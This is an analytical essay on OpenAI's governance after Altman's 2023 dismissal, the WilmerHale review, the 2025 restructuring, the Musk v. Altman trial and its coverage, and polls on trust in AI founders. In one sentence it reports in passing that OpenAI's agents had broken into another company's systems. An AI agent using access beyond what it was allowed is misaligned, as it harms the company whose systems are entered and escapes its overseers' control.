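The evidence is best on the board's preparation. WilmerHale, the law firm that later reviewed the affair for OpenAI, found that the directors had acted on a shortened timetable, had not warned important partners and had not expected to destabilise the company. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and the board inexperienced, and said he had expected employees not to feel strongly either way. The directors had chosen an interim chief executive who spent her two days in the job trying to bring Altman back. Neither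 source is disinterested. The new board had hired WilmerHale, and Sutskever still had a financial stake in OpenAI, which he thought was probably paying his lawyers. But their account reflects badly on Sutskever himself, and the board's own prediction of a seamless transition supports it.

Altman was less famous among the general public than the coverage suggests. Ortutay and O'Brien report that in 2026 fewer people in the jury pool knew of Altman than of Musk, even if they had used ChatGPT. Inside OpenAI, the people who started the revolt were not relying on magazine profiles for their view of him. Murati had given Sutskever much of the material against Altman. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Dupré, 2026) describes her 2026 testimony that Altman had told her something false about whether a new model needed a safety review. She still signed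 the letter, and may have thought that the company needed him even if he was dishonest.

The timing also suggests that press coverage was not the main reason Altman returned. Brockman and the researchers resigned on Friday, before a weekend of headlines could have influenced them, and investors were lobbying by Saturday. No director is known to have said that press coverage changed their vote. Coverage may have encouraged employees who were undecided on Monday, and it certainly didn't help the directors recruit allies. But Altman might well have stayed out, with the same headlines, if Microsoft had made no offer, or if the directors had lined up a willing successor and told the staff what they knew. His standing with investors and colleagues, who knew him first-hand, was a more serious obstacle for the directors than the coverage. Researchers who find that famous chief executives keep their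 jobs longer may be measuring a good deal of this first-hand standing as well as fame.

In May 2024, McCauley and Toner argued in The Economist that a company's own governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit, and that governments must therefore regulate AI. The five days between Altman's removal and his return are good evidence for their first claim, though a better-prepared board would have been a fairer test.

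### The review and its six paragraphs

Taylor and Summers hired WilmerHale in December 2023. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. On 8 March 2024 OpenAI published a six-paragraph summary of the findings.

According to the summary, WilmerHale concluded that the old board's statement had accurately described its decision and reasons, and that the board had acted within its "broad discretion". The firm also found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", and that the directors had not held a full inquiry or given him a chance to respond. These last two findings are hard to reconcile with the "deliberative review process" described in the statement the firm had called accurate. The full board then declared its confidence in Altman and returned him to his seat on it.

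"Did not mandate removal" is a weak finding. Very little conduct obliges a board to dismiss its chief executive, and the bylaws didn't require the directors to have an overwhelming reason. The summary leaves out whether Altman had misled the board, and about what, which people had been asking since November.

WilmerHale also found that concerns about product safety or the pace of development did not cause the dismissal. This corrected a popular story in which cautious directors had tried to slow down a reckless founder. Evans, for example, had written that the whole drama "came from trying to slow down AI". Still, some of the directors' complaints involved safety. In his memo, Sutskever accused Altman of misrepresenting the company lawyer's view on whether a model had to go before the internal safety board. Murati later testified about the same matter. The most likely explanation is that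 the directors doubted Altman would tell them if a model were dangerous, but did not think that any particular model was.

OpenAI has never published a fuller version of the summary, and later press reports said WilmerHale never wrote one. The summary is consistent with those reports, mentioning only that the firm briefed the committee "several times". Outsiders therefore had to rely on an account approved by directors who had already chosen to keep Altman, or wait for a court to compel a better one. Toner and McCauley responded to the summary by saying they had told the investigators that deception, manipulation and resistance to oversight should be unacceptable.

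### The restructuring of 2025

The revolt had shown that the nonprofit had strong legal control over OpenAI but weak control in practice. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed ending most of that legal control. The for-profit arm would become a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside investors' interests. The nonprofit would keep shares but lose its authority over the business.

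The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, could object to OpenAI's restructuring, and former employees, academics and campaigners lobbied them to do so. In May 2025 OpenAI agreed that the nonprofit would stay in control, but Not For Private Gain wrote to both offices that the revised plan still gave up too many protections for the charitable mission. The existing structure gave the business a legally enforceable duty to put that mission first, whereas directors of the new corporation would by default have no duty to favour it over investors.

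The conditions that the two attorneys general accepted in October 2025 partly answer that objection, because they require OpenAI Group's directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues. On other matters, such as pricing and lobbying, directors may also weigh shareholders' interests. Kolter, who chairs the nonprofit's safety committee, may attend the Group's board meetings as an observer. The duty to notify the regulators before a change of control also matters, because no outside authority had a formal role in the 2023 crisis.

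None of these conditions concerns the dismissal of a chief executive, and Altman now seems harder to remove. According to the newsletter Shopifreaks (2026), the bylaws OpenAI adopted in October 2025 require a two-thirds vote of the Group's non-employee directors to remove him, whereas a simple majority of the nonprofit's board used to be enough. The newsletter's source is an analysis by David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who was an expert witness for Musk and who calculated that Altman would need the support of only two other directors to keep his job.

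Yet the new rule would not have prevented his dismissal in 2023, when all three of the board's non-employee directors voted to remove him. They had no way to keep the company running afterwards, and a voting rule can't provide one. The Foundation's safety committee could face a similar difficulty if it stopped an important release and the staff objected, though it could at least turn to an attorney general.

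### What a profile of one man brought out

On 6 April 2026 The New Yorker published a long investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz under the founder-centred headline "Sam Altman May Control Our Future — Can He Be Trusted?" Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) describes the investigation's main material as memos compiled by OpenAI staff, including Sutskever and Dario Amodei, which Farrow and Marantz called "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". Some directors had taken the memos as proof that Altman could not be trusted with his role.

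Altman replied that Friday in a blog post, hours after somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at his house. He called the article "incendiary" and wrote that he had "underestimated the power of words and narratives", as quoted in TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to ‘Incendiary’ New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack*. He offered no evidence that the attacker had read the article. He also conceded that he had handled himself badly in the conflict with the previous board and caused "a huge mess for the company". The technology newsletter Platformer observed in *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* that Altman excels at reassuring people that he is on their side, which was also a theme of the profile. OpenAI's directors had answered the underlying allegations two years earlier, when they unanimously backed him after the WilmerHale review.

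The headline was a question about Altman's character, but much of the reporting covered how the institution worked: what staff had written down, which directors had seen it, and what they had concluded. Readers who had first seen the removal described as a coup in 2023 could now see that the directors had acted on a written record, whatever its quality.

Biographers had already produced facts of this kind. During Sutskever's deposition, lawyers questioned him about an article on the dismissal that Hagey had adapted from her biography of Altman. Sutskever confirmed under oath that he had been waiting until the make-up of the board would allow it to replace Altman, as the article reported, but denied its claim that he had expected employees to cheer. Although the biography focused on Altman's rise, it gave the public more information about the dismissal than OpenAI's six-paragraph statement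 had.

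## The Musk v. Altman trial and its press coverage

Much of the sworn testimony about Altman's dismissal exists because Elon Musk sued him. Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015, gave it $38 million in its early years and left its board in 2018. He first sued in February 2024, withdrew the case, and on 5 August 2024 filed a new one in federal court against Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI. He added Microsoft that November. The trial opened in Oakland, California, on 27 April 2026. After three weeks, the court ended the case without deciding the question that mattered for AI governance, which was whether OpenAI's leaders had broken a legal duty to keep the company to its charitable purpose.

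### What Musk had to prove

A charity can usually spend a donation on anything that serves its mission. But if the donor gives the money for a specific purpose, the gift may create a charitable trust, which obliges the charity to use it only for that purpose. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the jurors, as an example, that a gift to a hospital for research on a particular disease can create a trust, but a general gift to the hospital cannot.

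Local News Matters' *In the hands of humans* describes how each side applied this rule. Musk said he had paid to support the safe development of open-source AI, which anyone can use and modify, not to enrich anybody. OpenAI said he had simply supported a nonprofit. Musk also had to show that OpenAI's leaders had broken the trust, and he pointed to a 2023 deal that gave Microsoft valuable rights to OpenAI's technology and a larger share of its profits.

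Musk's second claim was unjust enrichment, meaning that the defendants had gained money they had no right to keep. Brockman's stake in OpenAI was worth $30 billion by the time of the trial. The third was that Microsoft had helped break the trust. OpenAI's strongest answer was that its nonprofit was worth $200 billion, which made it one of the richest charities in the world.

Musk originally accused the defendants of fraud too. In January 2026 the judge allowed his claim that OpenAI had duped him into donating to go to trial, Law360 reported. Musk dropped the fraud claims days before the trial began, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*. So the jury no longer had to decide whether Altman had lied to get Musk's money, although the lawyers kept arguing about Altman's honesty.

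Musk sought up to $134 billion for OpenAI's nonprofit, not himself, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. He also asked the judge to remove Altman and undo the company's for-profit status. A court order could have removed Altman without relying on OpenAI's directors, though it would not have stopped employees from following him out, as most had threatened to do in 2023.

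The nine jurors' verdict was only advisory. Gonzalez Rogers could have rejected it, although she had said she would probably follow it, and she alone would have chosen any remedy. Daily Journal's *Remedies phase in OpenAI charitable trust trial begins Monday* (2026) reported that she would start hearing arguments about remedies on the day the jury began deliberating.

### A verdict about dates

The verdict form had eight questions, according to MLex's *Jury will face eight questions to reach verdict in Musk v OpenAI* (2026). The first ones asked whether Musk had missed the legal deadline for suing. Each claim had its own cut-off date and failed if Musk knew, or should have known, before that date that he could bring it.

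| Claim | Defendants | Time limit | Cut-off date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of charitable trust | Altman, Brockman, OpenAI | 3 years | 5 August 2021 |
| Unjust enrichment | Altman, Brockman, OpenAI | 2 years | 5 August 2022 |
| Helping to breach the trust | Microsoft | 3 years | 14 November 2021 |

This put both sides in an awkward position. The defendants had to argue both that they had done nothing wrong and that Musk should have noticed the alleged wrongdoing years earlier. Microsoft's lawyer kept returning to a September 2020 tweet in which Musk said Microsoft had "captured" OpenAI. Musk had to explain why Microsoft's 2023 deal with OpenAI alarmed him when its 2019 and 2021 deals had not.

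On 18 May 2026 the jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Judge Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict the same day and dismissed the case. According to Michigan Public (2026), she saw "a substantial amount of evidence to support the jury's finding".

Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reported that the jury did not get past the first question on the verdict form. The court therefore never decided whether Musk's $38 million had created a charitable trust, whether the 2023 deal had broken it, whether Microsoft had helped, or whether anyone had been unjustly enriched. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* adds that OpenAI's defence, that Musk had behaved improperly by trying to hire away its staff for a rival business, also went undecided.

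Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. It is unclear whether he has done so. An appeal would be hard to win because appeals courts seldom overturn findings of fact. Fortune (2026) reported that the judge indicated that the date by which Musk should have known was a factual question. Even a successful appeal would probably lead only to more proceedings in the lower court, which has not decided the rest of the case.

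Press coverage probably had little effect on the verdict. After three weeks of testimony about two famous men, the jurors decided the case on a question about dates. But before the verdict, a friend of a reporter for Bay City News, a regional news agency, suggested that a jury divided on the big issues might agree on a technical one, and remarked that plenty of people disliked Altman (Local News Matters, 2026). If the jurors chose the deadline because they could not agree about the two men, the founders' reputations did matter. Nobody outside the jury room knows whether that happened, and the judge, who was free to disagree with the jury, thought the evidence on timing was strong.

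### What Roth found in 104 newspaper articles

In *Corporate Media Covers AI as a Contest of Elites*, an opinion article for the news site Truthout, Roth (2026) argues that the big newspapers treated the trial as a fight between two rich men. Andy Lee Roth is an editor at Project Censored, which campaigns for independent journalism. He draws on 104 articles about the lawsuit that he found in U.S. Major Dailies, ProQuest's database of large American newspapers.

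He noticed that reporters often used the word "titans", called the case a "blockbuster" and described the men's personalities, power struggles and clothes. The New York Times promised a close look at how two men together worth over $670 billion "function under extreme pressure". The Washington Post quoted a lawyer who said Altman had gone "toe-to-toe with the world's wealthiest man and won". The Times described the verdict as a blow to Musk's credibility and his chances in the AI race.

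Roth says reporters often claimed that the case would shape the future of AI but hardly ever examined whose future that was, and that they missed the chance to show how ordinary people might have a say in how companies develop AI. He mentions one exception, a Times article quoting Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the dangers of AI. Tegmark said AI was "less regulated in America than sandwiches".

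Roth's article is a useful collection of examples, but it can't show how common they were. He does not give his search terms or dates, and he published no coding scheme, meaning written rules for classifying articles that let others check the results. His quotations could come from ten of the 104 articles or from ninety. He also gives no count to support his claim that newspapers "almost never" addressed how AI is shifting power.

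Reporters also had an excuse for saying little about the dangers of AI. On the first day, Gonzalez Rogers told Musk's lawyers that this was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", so anyone who reported only what happened in the courtroom would have heard little about those dangers. Roth quotes her but thinks newspapers should have gone further. They could have done so in separate articles, and some coverage did raise the subject. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), for instance, turned to the unresolved questions about AI's risks right after explaining that the judge had kept them out of the trial.

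Roth's list of omissions mostly concerns AI's effects on society. For AI governance, it would be more useful to know how many of the 104 articles explained what duties OpenAI's leaders owe the nonprofit, or who enforces those duties now that Musk has lost. The lawyer was right that Altman "won" the trial, but without that explanation a reader could easily conclude that the court had approved OpenAI's conduct.

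### What contest coverage does to readers

Roth writes that "horse race" election coverage, which concentrates on who is ahead, makes people trust politicians and news outlets less and leaves them less informed. Good evidence supports much of this. In the 1990s, Joseph Cappella and Kathleen Hall Jamieson had people follow news about a Philadelphia mayoral election, and those whose news covered the candidates' strategies became more cynical than those whose news covered the issues. Alon Zoizner's 2021 meta-analysis of many such studies found that strategic coverage increased cynicism and reduced what people learnt about the issues.

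Roth then says that "the same is true" of contest frames in AI news, but he cites no study of AI news. Cynicism may also have a different effect there, leading readers to ask for stricter laws on AI, whereas in elections it may keep voters at home, which hurts democracy.

Coverage of a contest also attracts readers. Before the 2000 presidential election, Shanto Iyengar, Helmut Norpoth and Kyu Hahn gave a sample of Americans a CD of campaign news and recorded what they chose to open. Many chose reports about the horse race. Some people who read about the feud between Musk and Altman would never have opened an article about charitable trusts, and without coverage of the feud they would probably have read nothing about the case.

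### Why character belonged in the story

Reporters could not have covered the trial accurately without discussing the two men's characters. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026), no decisive document had emerged after two weeks, and Gonzalez Rogers said the case "boils down to who the jurors are going to believe". OpenAI's lawyers accordingly presented Musk as a jealous competitor who had wanted control, while Musk's lawyers called Altman a liar who had repeatedly deceived his directors, co-founders and employees. The question about dates also depended partly on whether jurors believed Musk's account of when he had become suspicious.

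Jurors, however, had to judge whether a witness was telling the truth about particular events, a narrower task than assessing character in a magazine profile. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) addressed the broader question of whether either man could be trusted to put AI safety before money and control. That is a reasonable question for voters and customers, but the judge had not put it to the jury, and no verdict could have settled it.

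The personal feud also exposed information that the companies would have preferred to keep private, because each side had reason to embarrass the other. In a 2018 email, Musk told OpenAI's other founders that the work needed "billions per year immediately or forget it", according to an analysis carried by AM 870 The Answer. Brockman testified that the mission was his first priority, but his journal contained notes on how he might make a billion dollars, as Piedmont Exedra's *The jury leaves us hanging* reported. Under cross-examination, Musk appeared to admit that xAI had "partly" used OpenAI's models to train its own.

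People outside the case can also use evidence from it. By February 2026, after excerpts from Brockman's journal had become public through Musk's case, authors and newspapers suing OpenAI over copyright were demanding the journal too, and OpenAI was asking a New York judge to deny their request. One Bay City News reporter was glad that Altman and others were now on record as committed to AI safety. Regulators could quote Altman's words back to him, as they could with his testimony to Congress.

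### What daily reporters explained

Roth's archive covers only large newspapers. Bay City News had written 33 articles about the case by the time the jury began deliberating, and several local news sites in northern California published them. The one that Local News Matters published just before deliberations explained what a charitable trust is, why each deadline mattered, and why the judge did not have to follow the jury. Headlines in The Mendocino Voice's *Musk v. Altman* show that Bay City News also covered the eighth day of the trial, when the witnesses were a former OpenAI safety employee, a director who had voted to fire Altman, and an expert on nonprofit governance.

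Bay City News also covered the trial as a contest. It illustrated the series with cartoons, described OpenAI's lawyers as clubbing Musk with a baseball bat, and reported the odds on two betting sites. On one, Kalshi, Musk's chance of winning fell from 40% before jury selection to 17% just before deliberations. The reporters cautioned against reading anything into these numbers. They explained the law and followed the fight in the same article, which suggests that covering a trial as a contest need not push out governance if a reporter has enough space.

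On an episode page, KQED, San Francisco's public broadcaster, compared the trial to a soap opera, citing its secret diary entries and pleading text messages, and then asked what it was all for. The page's reading list includes a Wired article about the cushions people brought to court. KQED's Rachael Myrow was much plainer on national radio. Asked to remind listeners of Musk's claims, she began with OpenAI's founding as a nonprofit and the for-profit subsidiary built on top of it, according to the transcript from KDLL (2026).

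These examples show the coverage available to people who looked for it. Most Americans who followed the trial probably did so through bigger outlets and shorter reports. *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026), from a San Francisco television station, introduced the parties as "bickering billionaires" in its first sentence, before explaining the lawsuit.

### Proposals for better reporting, and how far anyone has tested them

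Critics of this coverage want different things. Roth borrows his main rule from Jay Rosen, a journalism professor, who tells political reporters to cover "not the odds, but the stakes". He also recommends two guides. One is from the FrameWorks Institute, which studies how to communicate about social issues, and advises journalists and campaigners to present AI as a matter of the public good, not consumer choice. The other, *Algorithmic Literacy for Journalists*, is published by Roth's own organisation, Project Censored, and offers questions to ask about a new AI system and advice on finding sources outside the industry.

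The media critic Jeff Jarvis argues that the press treats the heads of AI companies as experts when it should be investigating their beliefs, such as longtermism, the view that the distant future should weigh heavily in decisions today. In *They're Covering the Wrong AI Story*, Downes (2026) summarises Jarvis's essay and finds it overstated and too long but "not wrong". On this view, news about AI has too little about Altman and Musk, or at least too little of the right kind. Coverage of their beliefs might still lead readers to think that the remedy is a chief executive with better opinions.

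Roth also cites research by Trusting News, an organisation that trains journalists, as support for more explanatory reporting. Trusting News' *AI literacy content builds trust and engagement across audiences* describes surveys of 2,039 people from an online panel and 275 from the audiences of ten newsrooms. Each panel member saw one of three cards made for newsrooms, chosen at random. One explained what AI can and cannot do, another how to spot AI-generated content, and the third how to protect family and friends from AI's dangers.

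Afterwards, 48% of the panel said they trusted the news organisation more, 43% said about the same and 7% said less. Among people with little or no trust in news, 35% said their trust had risen, and about a third said they would return to the organisation for information. Roth's summary says that even these audiences became more willing to return, but most of them did not say they would.

The cards were assigned at random, so they can be compared fairly. The card about protecting family and friends raised trust for 54% of those who saw it, compared with 38% for the card about what AI can do. But everyone on the panel saw a card, so there was no comparison group to test whether an ordinary article would have done just as well. People also reported their own reactions, right after seeing a single card. Most panel members said the card mainly reviewed things they already knew, and 59% had about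 as many questions about AI as before.

Earlier research by the same organisation gives reason for caution about what audiences say they want. In 2024, 94% of people wanted journalists to disclose their use of AI, but more than a third said they trusted the story less when newsrooms did so, according to WYSU's *People want journalists to say when they use AI* (2026).

None of the three cards was about a founder, a lawsuit or a contest, so the study does not test Roth's proposal. Researchers could easily test it directly with articles from the trial. They could randomly assign people to read either a report about the "titans" or one of equal length about the charitable trust, and ask them a week later whether the court had found that OpenAI kept to its mission. They would also need to let some people choose between the two reports, because an explanation of trust law can only inform people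 who choose to read it.

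## How opinions of founders affect trust in AI companies

More than half of Americans have no opinion of Sam Altman. In April 2026 the polling company Verasight asked 2,000 adults what they thought of several technology executives. Verasight's *Many Americans don't know who Sam Altman is* (2026) reports that 31% were unfamiliar with him, 24% were neutral, 28% had an unfavourable opinion and 18% a favourable one.

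In a Verasight survey, 18% of Americans viewed Sam Altman favourably and 28% unfavourably. The rest, including people who had never heard of him, took neither side. Among those who took a side, about 39% viewed him favourably, so most disliked him, though by a smaller margin than the 18% suggests. Verasight listed him as "Sam Altman (OpenAI)", so some respondents who barely knew his name may have given their opinion of ChatGPT.

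Verasight's *Americans have a negative view of Elon Musk* (2026) reports that only 2% of its sample were not familiar with Musk, while 47% viewed him unfavourably and 34% favourably. His AI company, xAI, is much less well known. In *What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?*, Alvarez, Clark and Halsey (2026) asked 2,187 registered voters which companies on a list they had heard of. OpenAI was familiar to 74%, Anthropic to 47% and xAI to only 15%. Just 1.8% said they had heard of Moros, a company the researchers had made up, which suggests that few respondents ticked names at random. Some voters may know xAI's chatbot, Grok, without knowing who makes it.

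Altman's obscurity limits how much his personality can directly affect trust in OpenAI. The 28% of adults who dislike him are the most who could distrust the company for that reason, and many of them probably have other reasons. He can still affect trust among people who have never heard of him, because he helps decide what ChatGPT does and how OpenAI treats its users. Readers can also adopt a reporter's low opinion of OpenAI and forget its chief executive's name.

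Polls differ on how unpopular Altman is. Tech Oversight (2025), which campaigns for tighter rules on large technology companies, reported in June that 50% of Americans disapproved of him and that his net rating was minus 36 points, which implies that about 14% approved. That is more than three critics for every admirer, compared with about three for every two in Verasight's poll. Tech Oversight's questionnaire also asked about chief executives "taking actions to appear more MAGA", which may have made respondents more critical if that question came first.

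### The poll that put Amodei near the bottom

A poll of young Americans published by CNBC in August 2026 found little trust in any of the nine AI executives it covered. Generation Lab, a firm that surveys young people, asked just over 1,000 adults aged 18 to 34 which executives they trusted "to act responsibly on AI". According to TechSpot, Satya Nadella of Microsoft did best with 35%, followed by Altman with 31%, Musk with 30%, Zuckerberg with 29%, Sundar Pichai with 26% and Dario Amodei with 24%. Peter Thiel and Alex Karp of Palantir, a company that sells data analysis to armies and immigration authorities, came last with 21% and 19%.

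*Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately* (Wilkins, 2026) gives the "don't trust" figures for five of the nine: 81% for Karp, 79% for Thiel, 71% for Zuckerberg, 70% for Musk and 69% for Altman. For each man, the shares who trusted and didn't trust him add up to exactly 100%, so either respondents had only two answers to choose from, or CNBC excluded unsure respondents from its percentages. If there were only two answers, a person who had never heard of Amodei had to guess, skip the question or choose "don't trust".

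Many people probably had not heard of Amodei. Verasight's *Half of Americans don't know who Dario Amodei is* (2026) found that 50% of adults were not familiar with him, and its *Many Americans don't know who Jensen Huang is* (2026) found that 45% were not familiar with Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. The table compares Verasight's results for all adults with CNBC's for young adults.

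| Executive | Not familiar | Favourable | Unfavourable | Favourable share of those with a view | Trusted on AI, ages 18–34 (CNBC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | 2% | 34% | 47% | 42% | 30% |
| Sam Altman | 31% | 18% | 28% | 39% | 31% |
| Jensen Huang | 45% | 18% | 12% | 60% | between 26% and 29% |
| Dario Amodei | 50% | 12% | 13% | 48% | 24% |

Among people with a view, Huang and Amodei are more popular than Musk and Altman, yet young adults were less likely to say they trusted them. A forced choice between "trust" and "don't trust" would produce this reversal if enough people who didn't know Huang or Amodei chose "don't trust". Suppose that half of CNBC's respondents did not know Amodei and all of them chose "don't trust". The 24% who trusted him would then be 48% of the people who knew him. The same calculation for Altman, with 31% not knowing him, gives 45%, so Amodei's apparent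 disadvantage would disappear.

This is an extreme case, and the two polls are not strictly comparable, because liking someone is different from trusting him with AI. Young adults may also know Amodei better than older adults do, since Alvarez and colleagues found that younger voters were more aware of AI companies in general. Fame cannot explain the whole ranking, because Nadella came first and is probably less famous than Musk or Zuckerberg. Altman came second even though OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems weeks earlier.

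The coverage made the result sound more hostile than it was. The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026) put the finding about Amodei in its headline without mentioning how many people know who he is. Wilkins's headline uses the words "hate" and "passionately", but someone who has never heard of Amodei neither trusts nor hates him.

### Reputations of the companies

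OpenAI's reputation depends much more on a person's party than it did two years ago. In the Axios Harris Poll 100, which scores the reputations of America's most visible brands, OpenAI scored one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and by 2026 the gap was 12 points, Axios reported. The article called the company "Sam Altman's OpenAI". The gap also widened for Nvidia, Meta, X and TikTok, which have different leaders, so President Trump's support for AI is a more likely cause than anything Altman did, though executives who courted Trump may have helped link the technology to him.

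Anthropic had a gap of one point, despite its public quarrel with the Trump administration over surveillance and autonomous weapons. It ranked 15th overall, while OpenAI ranked 68th. Harris has traditionally asked people to rate only companies they know, so being little known does not lower a company's score. Amodei is also more popular than Altman among people with a view of either, so the founders rank in the same order as their companies. People may judge Anthropic by their opinion of Amodei, or they may judge Amodei by what Anthropic did.

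Open-ended answers suggest what people think about when they rate a company. For Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026), 1,087 adults recorded spoken answers to questions about AI in March and April 2026. Most had little to say about particular AI companies because they could not tell them apart. Those with opinions mostly talked about how companies behaved, such as how they handled personal data or whether they put profit first. Several praised Anthropic for its stand against the military's demands.

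Grok was different because people's reactions to it depended less on the product than on what they already thought of Musk, according to Slingshot Strategies. But the pollsters had told respondents that Musk owned Grok and asked what they thought of that, so most answers were bound to be about him. In another question, the pollsters described the sexualised images of women and children that Grok had generated. Many respondents blamed Musk personally, although 13% had not heard of the incident.

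### Trust in companies and support for regulation

Trust in AI companies matters for AI governance if it changes what people want their governments to do. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) looked for this link in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, using a survey of 1,099 American adults from May to July 2023. To measure trust, they asked respondents how much they trusted the companies, whether the creators of language models put safety before profit, and whether creators could control their AI. They also measured support for slowing AI development and for banning some advanced AI, including AI smarter than humans.

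People who trusted the companies more supported both policies less. Bullock and colleagues adjusted for age, income, politics and other characteristics, and for trust in government and in AI itself. They found that when trust in the companies was one standard deviation higher, support for slowing AI was 0.27 standard deviations lower and support for bans was 0.11 lower. (A standard deviation measures how much people's answers vary.) On the survey's seven-point scales, someone who trusted the companies about 1.8 points more would support a slowdown about 0.4 points less.

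The link between trust in AI companies and views on regulation weakened once Bullock and colleagues adjusted for how dangerous people thought AI was. For slowing AI it fell from 0.27 to 0.14, or about 0.2 points on the scale, and for bans it disappeared. If fear of AI makes people both distrust the companies and want rules, 0.14 is the better estimate of the effect of trust. If trusting the companies makes people less afraid, and they then see less need for rules, the adjustment removes part of the effect and 0.27 is closer. A survey that questions people only once cannot distinguish these explanations, nor can it rule out that disliking regulation leads people to trust the companies.

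The questions were also about companies rather than founders, and people answered them before Altman's dismissal, Musk's lawsuit and Anthropic's dispute with the government. The answers suggest that a trusted founder could slightly weaken support for regulation by making his company seem trustworthy. An unpopular founder may strengthen support by less, because it is already high. In CNBC's poll, 40% of young adults wanted the federal government to set rules for AI, 36% preferred an independent expert body and 8% wanted no regulation.

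### What Musk's politics cost Tesla

None of these surveys shows that a founder changed anyone's opinion of his company. The best evidence that this can happen comes from the car industry. *The Musk Partisan Effect on Tesla Sales* (Gillingham, Kotchen and colleagues, 2025) estimates how many American sales Tesla lost because of Musk's politics. Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, spent about $300 million supporting Republicans in the 2024 election and then led the Trump administration's cost-cutting drive. In NBC polls, the share of Democrats with a negative view of him rose from 28% in August 2021 to 92% in March 2025. Democrats had been far more likely than Republicans to buy a Tesla.

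Tesla also had old models and new competitors in those years, so a fall in sales after 2022 would by itself be weak evidence that Musk's politics put buyers off. Gillingham and colleagues therefore compared counties, using monthly registrations of new electric and hybrid cars from March 2020 to April 2025 and each county's share of Democratic votes. Old models and competition should put off buyers of both parties to a similar degree, but Musk's politics should reduce Tesla's sales more in counties with more Democrats.

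This kind of comparison normally assumes that, without Musk's politics, Tesla's sales in Democratic and Republican counties would have followed parallel trends. But before October 2022, sales were growing faster in Democratic counties. Gillingham and colleagues dealt with this in two ways.

One estimate extends the earlier trend in a straight line. It compares the sales implied by the data for an imaginary county where everyone votes Democratic with those for one where everyone votes Republican. Before October 2022, the Democratic county's lead in monthly Tesla sales grew by about 0.15 cars per 10,000 registered vehicles each month. Afterwards it shrank by about 0.05 a month, a change in trend of about 0.2 a month. After 30 months, the Democratic county was therefore buying roughly six fewer Teslas a month per 10,000 vehicles than the old trend implied.

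The other method compared Teslas with other electric and hybrid cars in the same counties. This allows for the possibility that Democrats were becoming keener on electric cars in general, and the trends before October 2022 fitted it much better. The method requires an assumption about how many people who gave up on Tesla bought a different electric or hybrid car. Gillingham and colleagues assumed that all of them did, because the first method had found that almost all did.

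The straight-line method gave an estimate of 1.02 million lost Tesla sales between October 2022 and April 2025, equal to 67% of actual sales in the period. The comparison with other cars gave 1.26 million, or 83%. The study estimates that Tesla's monthly sales would have been about 150% higher by early 2025 without Musk's politics.

Axios' *Musk's political foray cost Tesla huge sales, Yale study finds* reported that industry analysts doubted the study's estimates, which imply that Tesla would have averaged about a million US sales a year without Musk's political activity. The article noted that Tesla's best US year was 2023, with about 671,000 sales. Gillingham replied that Tesla had planned for even more than a million and was still expanding production when sales stopped growing. But companies often miss their plans for other reasons.

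CleanTechnica's *Study Showing Elon Musk Politics Cost Tesla 1 Million Sales Is Wrong* lists other possible causes of Tesla's lost sales, including a stale range of models, growing competition and a market in which many likely buyers already owned a Tesla. Despite its title, the article concludes that the estimate sounds about right. Stale models do little to weaken the study's comparison of Democratic and Republican counties unless they put off Democrats more than Republicans. The shortage of new buyers is a stronger objection, because Democratic counties had bought the most Teslas and would have run out of willing buyers sooner. Comparing Teslas with other electric cars does not solve this problem, since most other makers had sold fewer cars and had more potential customers left.

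Gillingham and colleagues also had to assume that Musk's politics had no effect on Republicans' purchases. They tested this with a YouGov survey from March 2025, in which 71% of Democratic voters gave Musk as at least part of their reason for not wanting a Tesla. Among Republican voters, 7% said the same and 3% said he made them want one. Adjusting for these answers would lower the estimate by up to 5% or raise it by up to 8%. Tesla very probably lost many sales because of Musk, but the figure of a million is much less certain because it depends on how a fast-growing company would otherwise have done over two and a half years.

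The study measures reactions to Musk's conduct but cannot separate the effect of press coverage. Many Democrats would have objected to his donations and government job regardless of how reporters described them. Gillingham and colleagues cite another study, by Liu, Boothman and Graham, that used news coverage to score the image of Tesla and Musk in several states. Tesla had a larger market share when the score was better, but Musk's conduct could have affected both.

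### Why car sales are an imperfect guide to views on AI rules

A driver who dislikes Musk can buy another electric car and give up very little, so sales are a sensitive measure of dislike. Switching between chatbots might work the same way. Support for a law is different because someone who distrusts Altman cannot choose a stricter AI law as they would a product, and may not care enough about him to vote for a candidate who promises one.

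Partisan views of a founder would also affect lawmaking differently from sales. Musk could alienate Democrats without attracting Republicans, and Tesla lost sales overall because Democrats had been its best customers. In Congress, however, a law usually needs votes from both parties. If a partisan founder made Democrats keener on regulating his company and Republicans less keen, average support might not change, but the law could become harder to pass.

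A Tesla is visible to the neighbours, and some owners put stickers on their cars saying they bought them before they knew what Musk was like. People use chatbots in private, and can easily do so while wanting stricter rules for the companies behind them. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) notes that young adults have become more negative about AI while adopting it.

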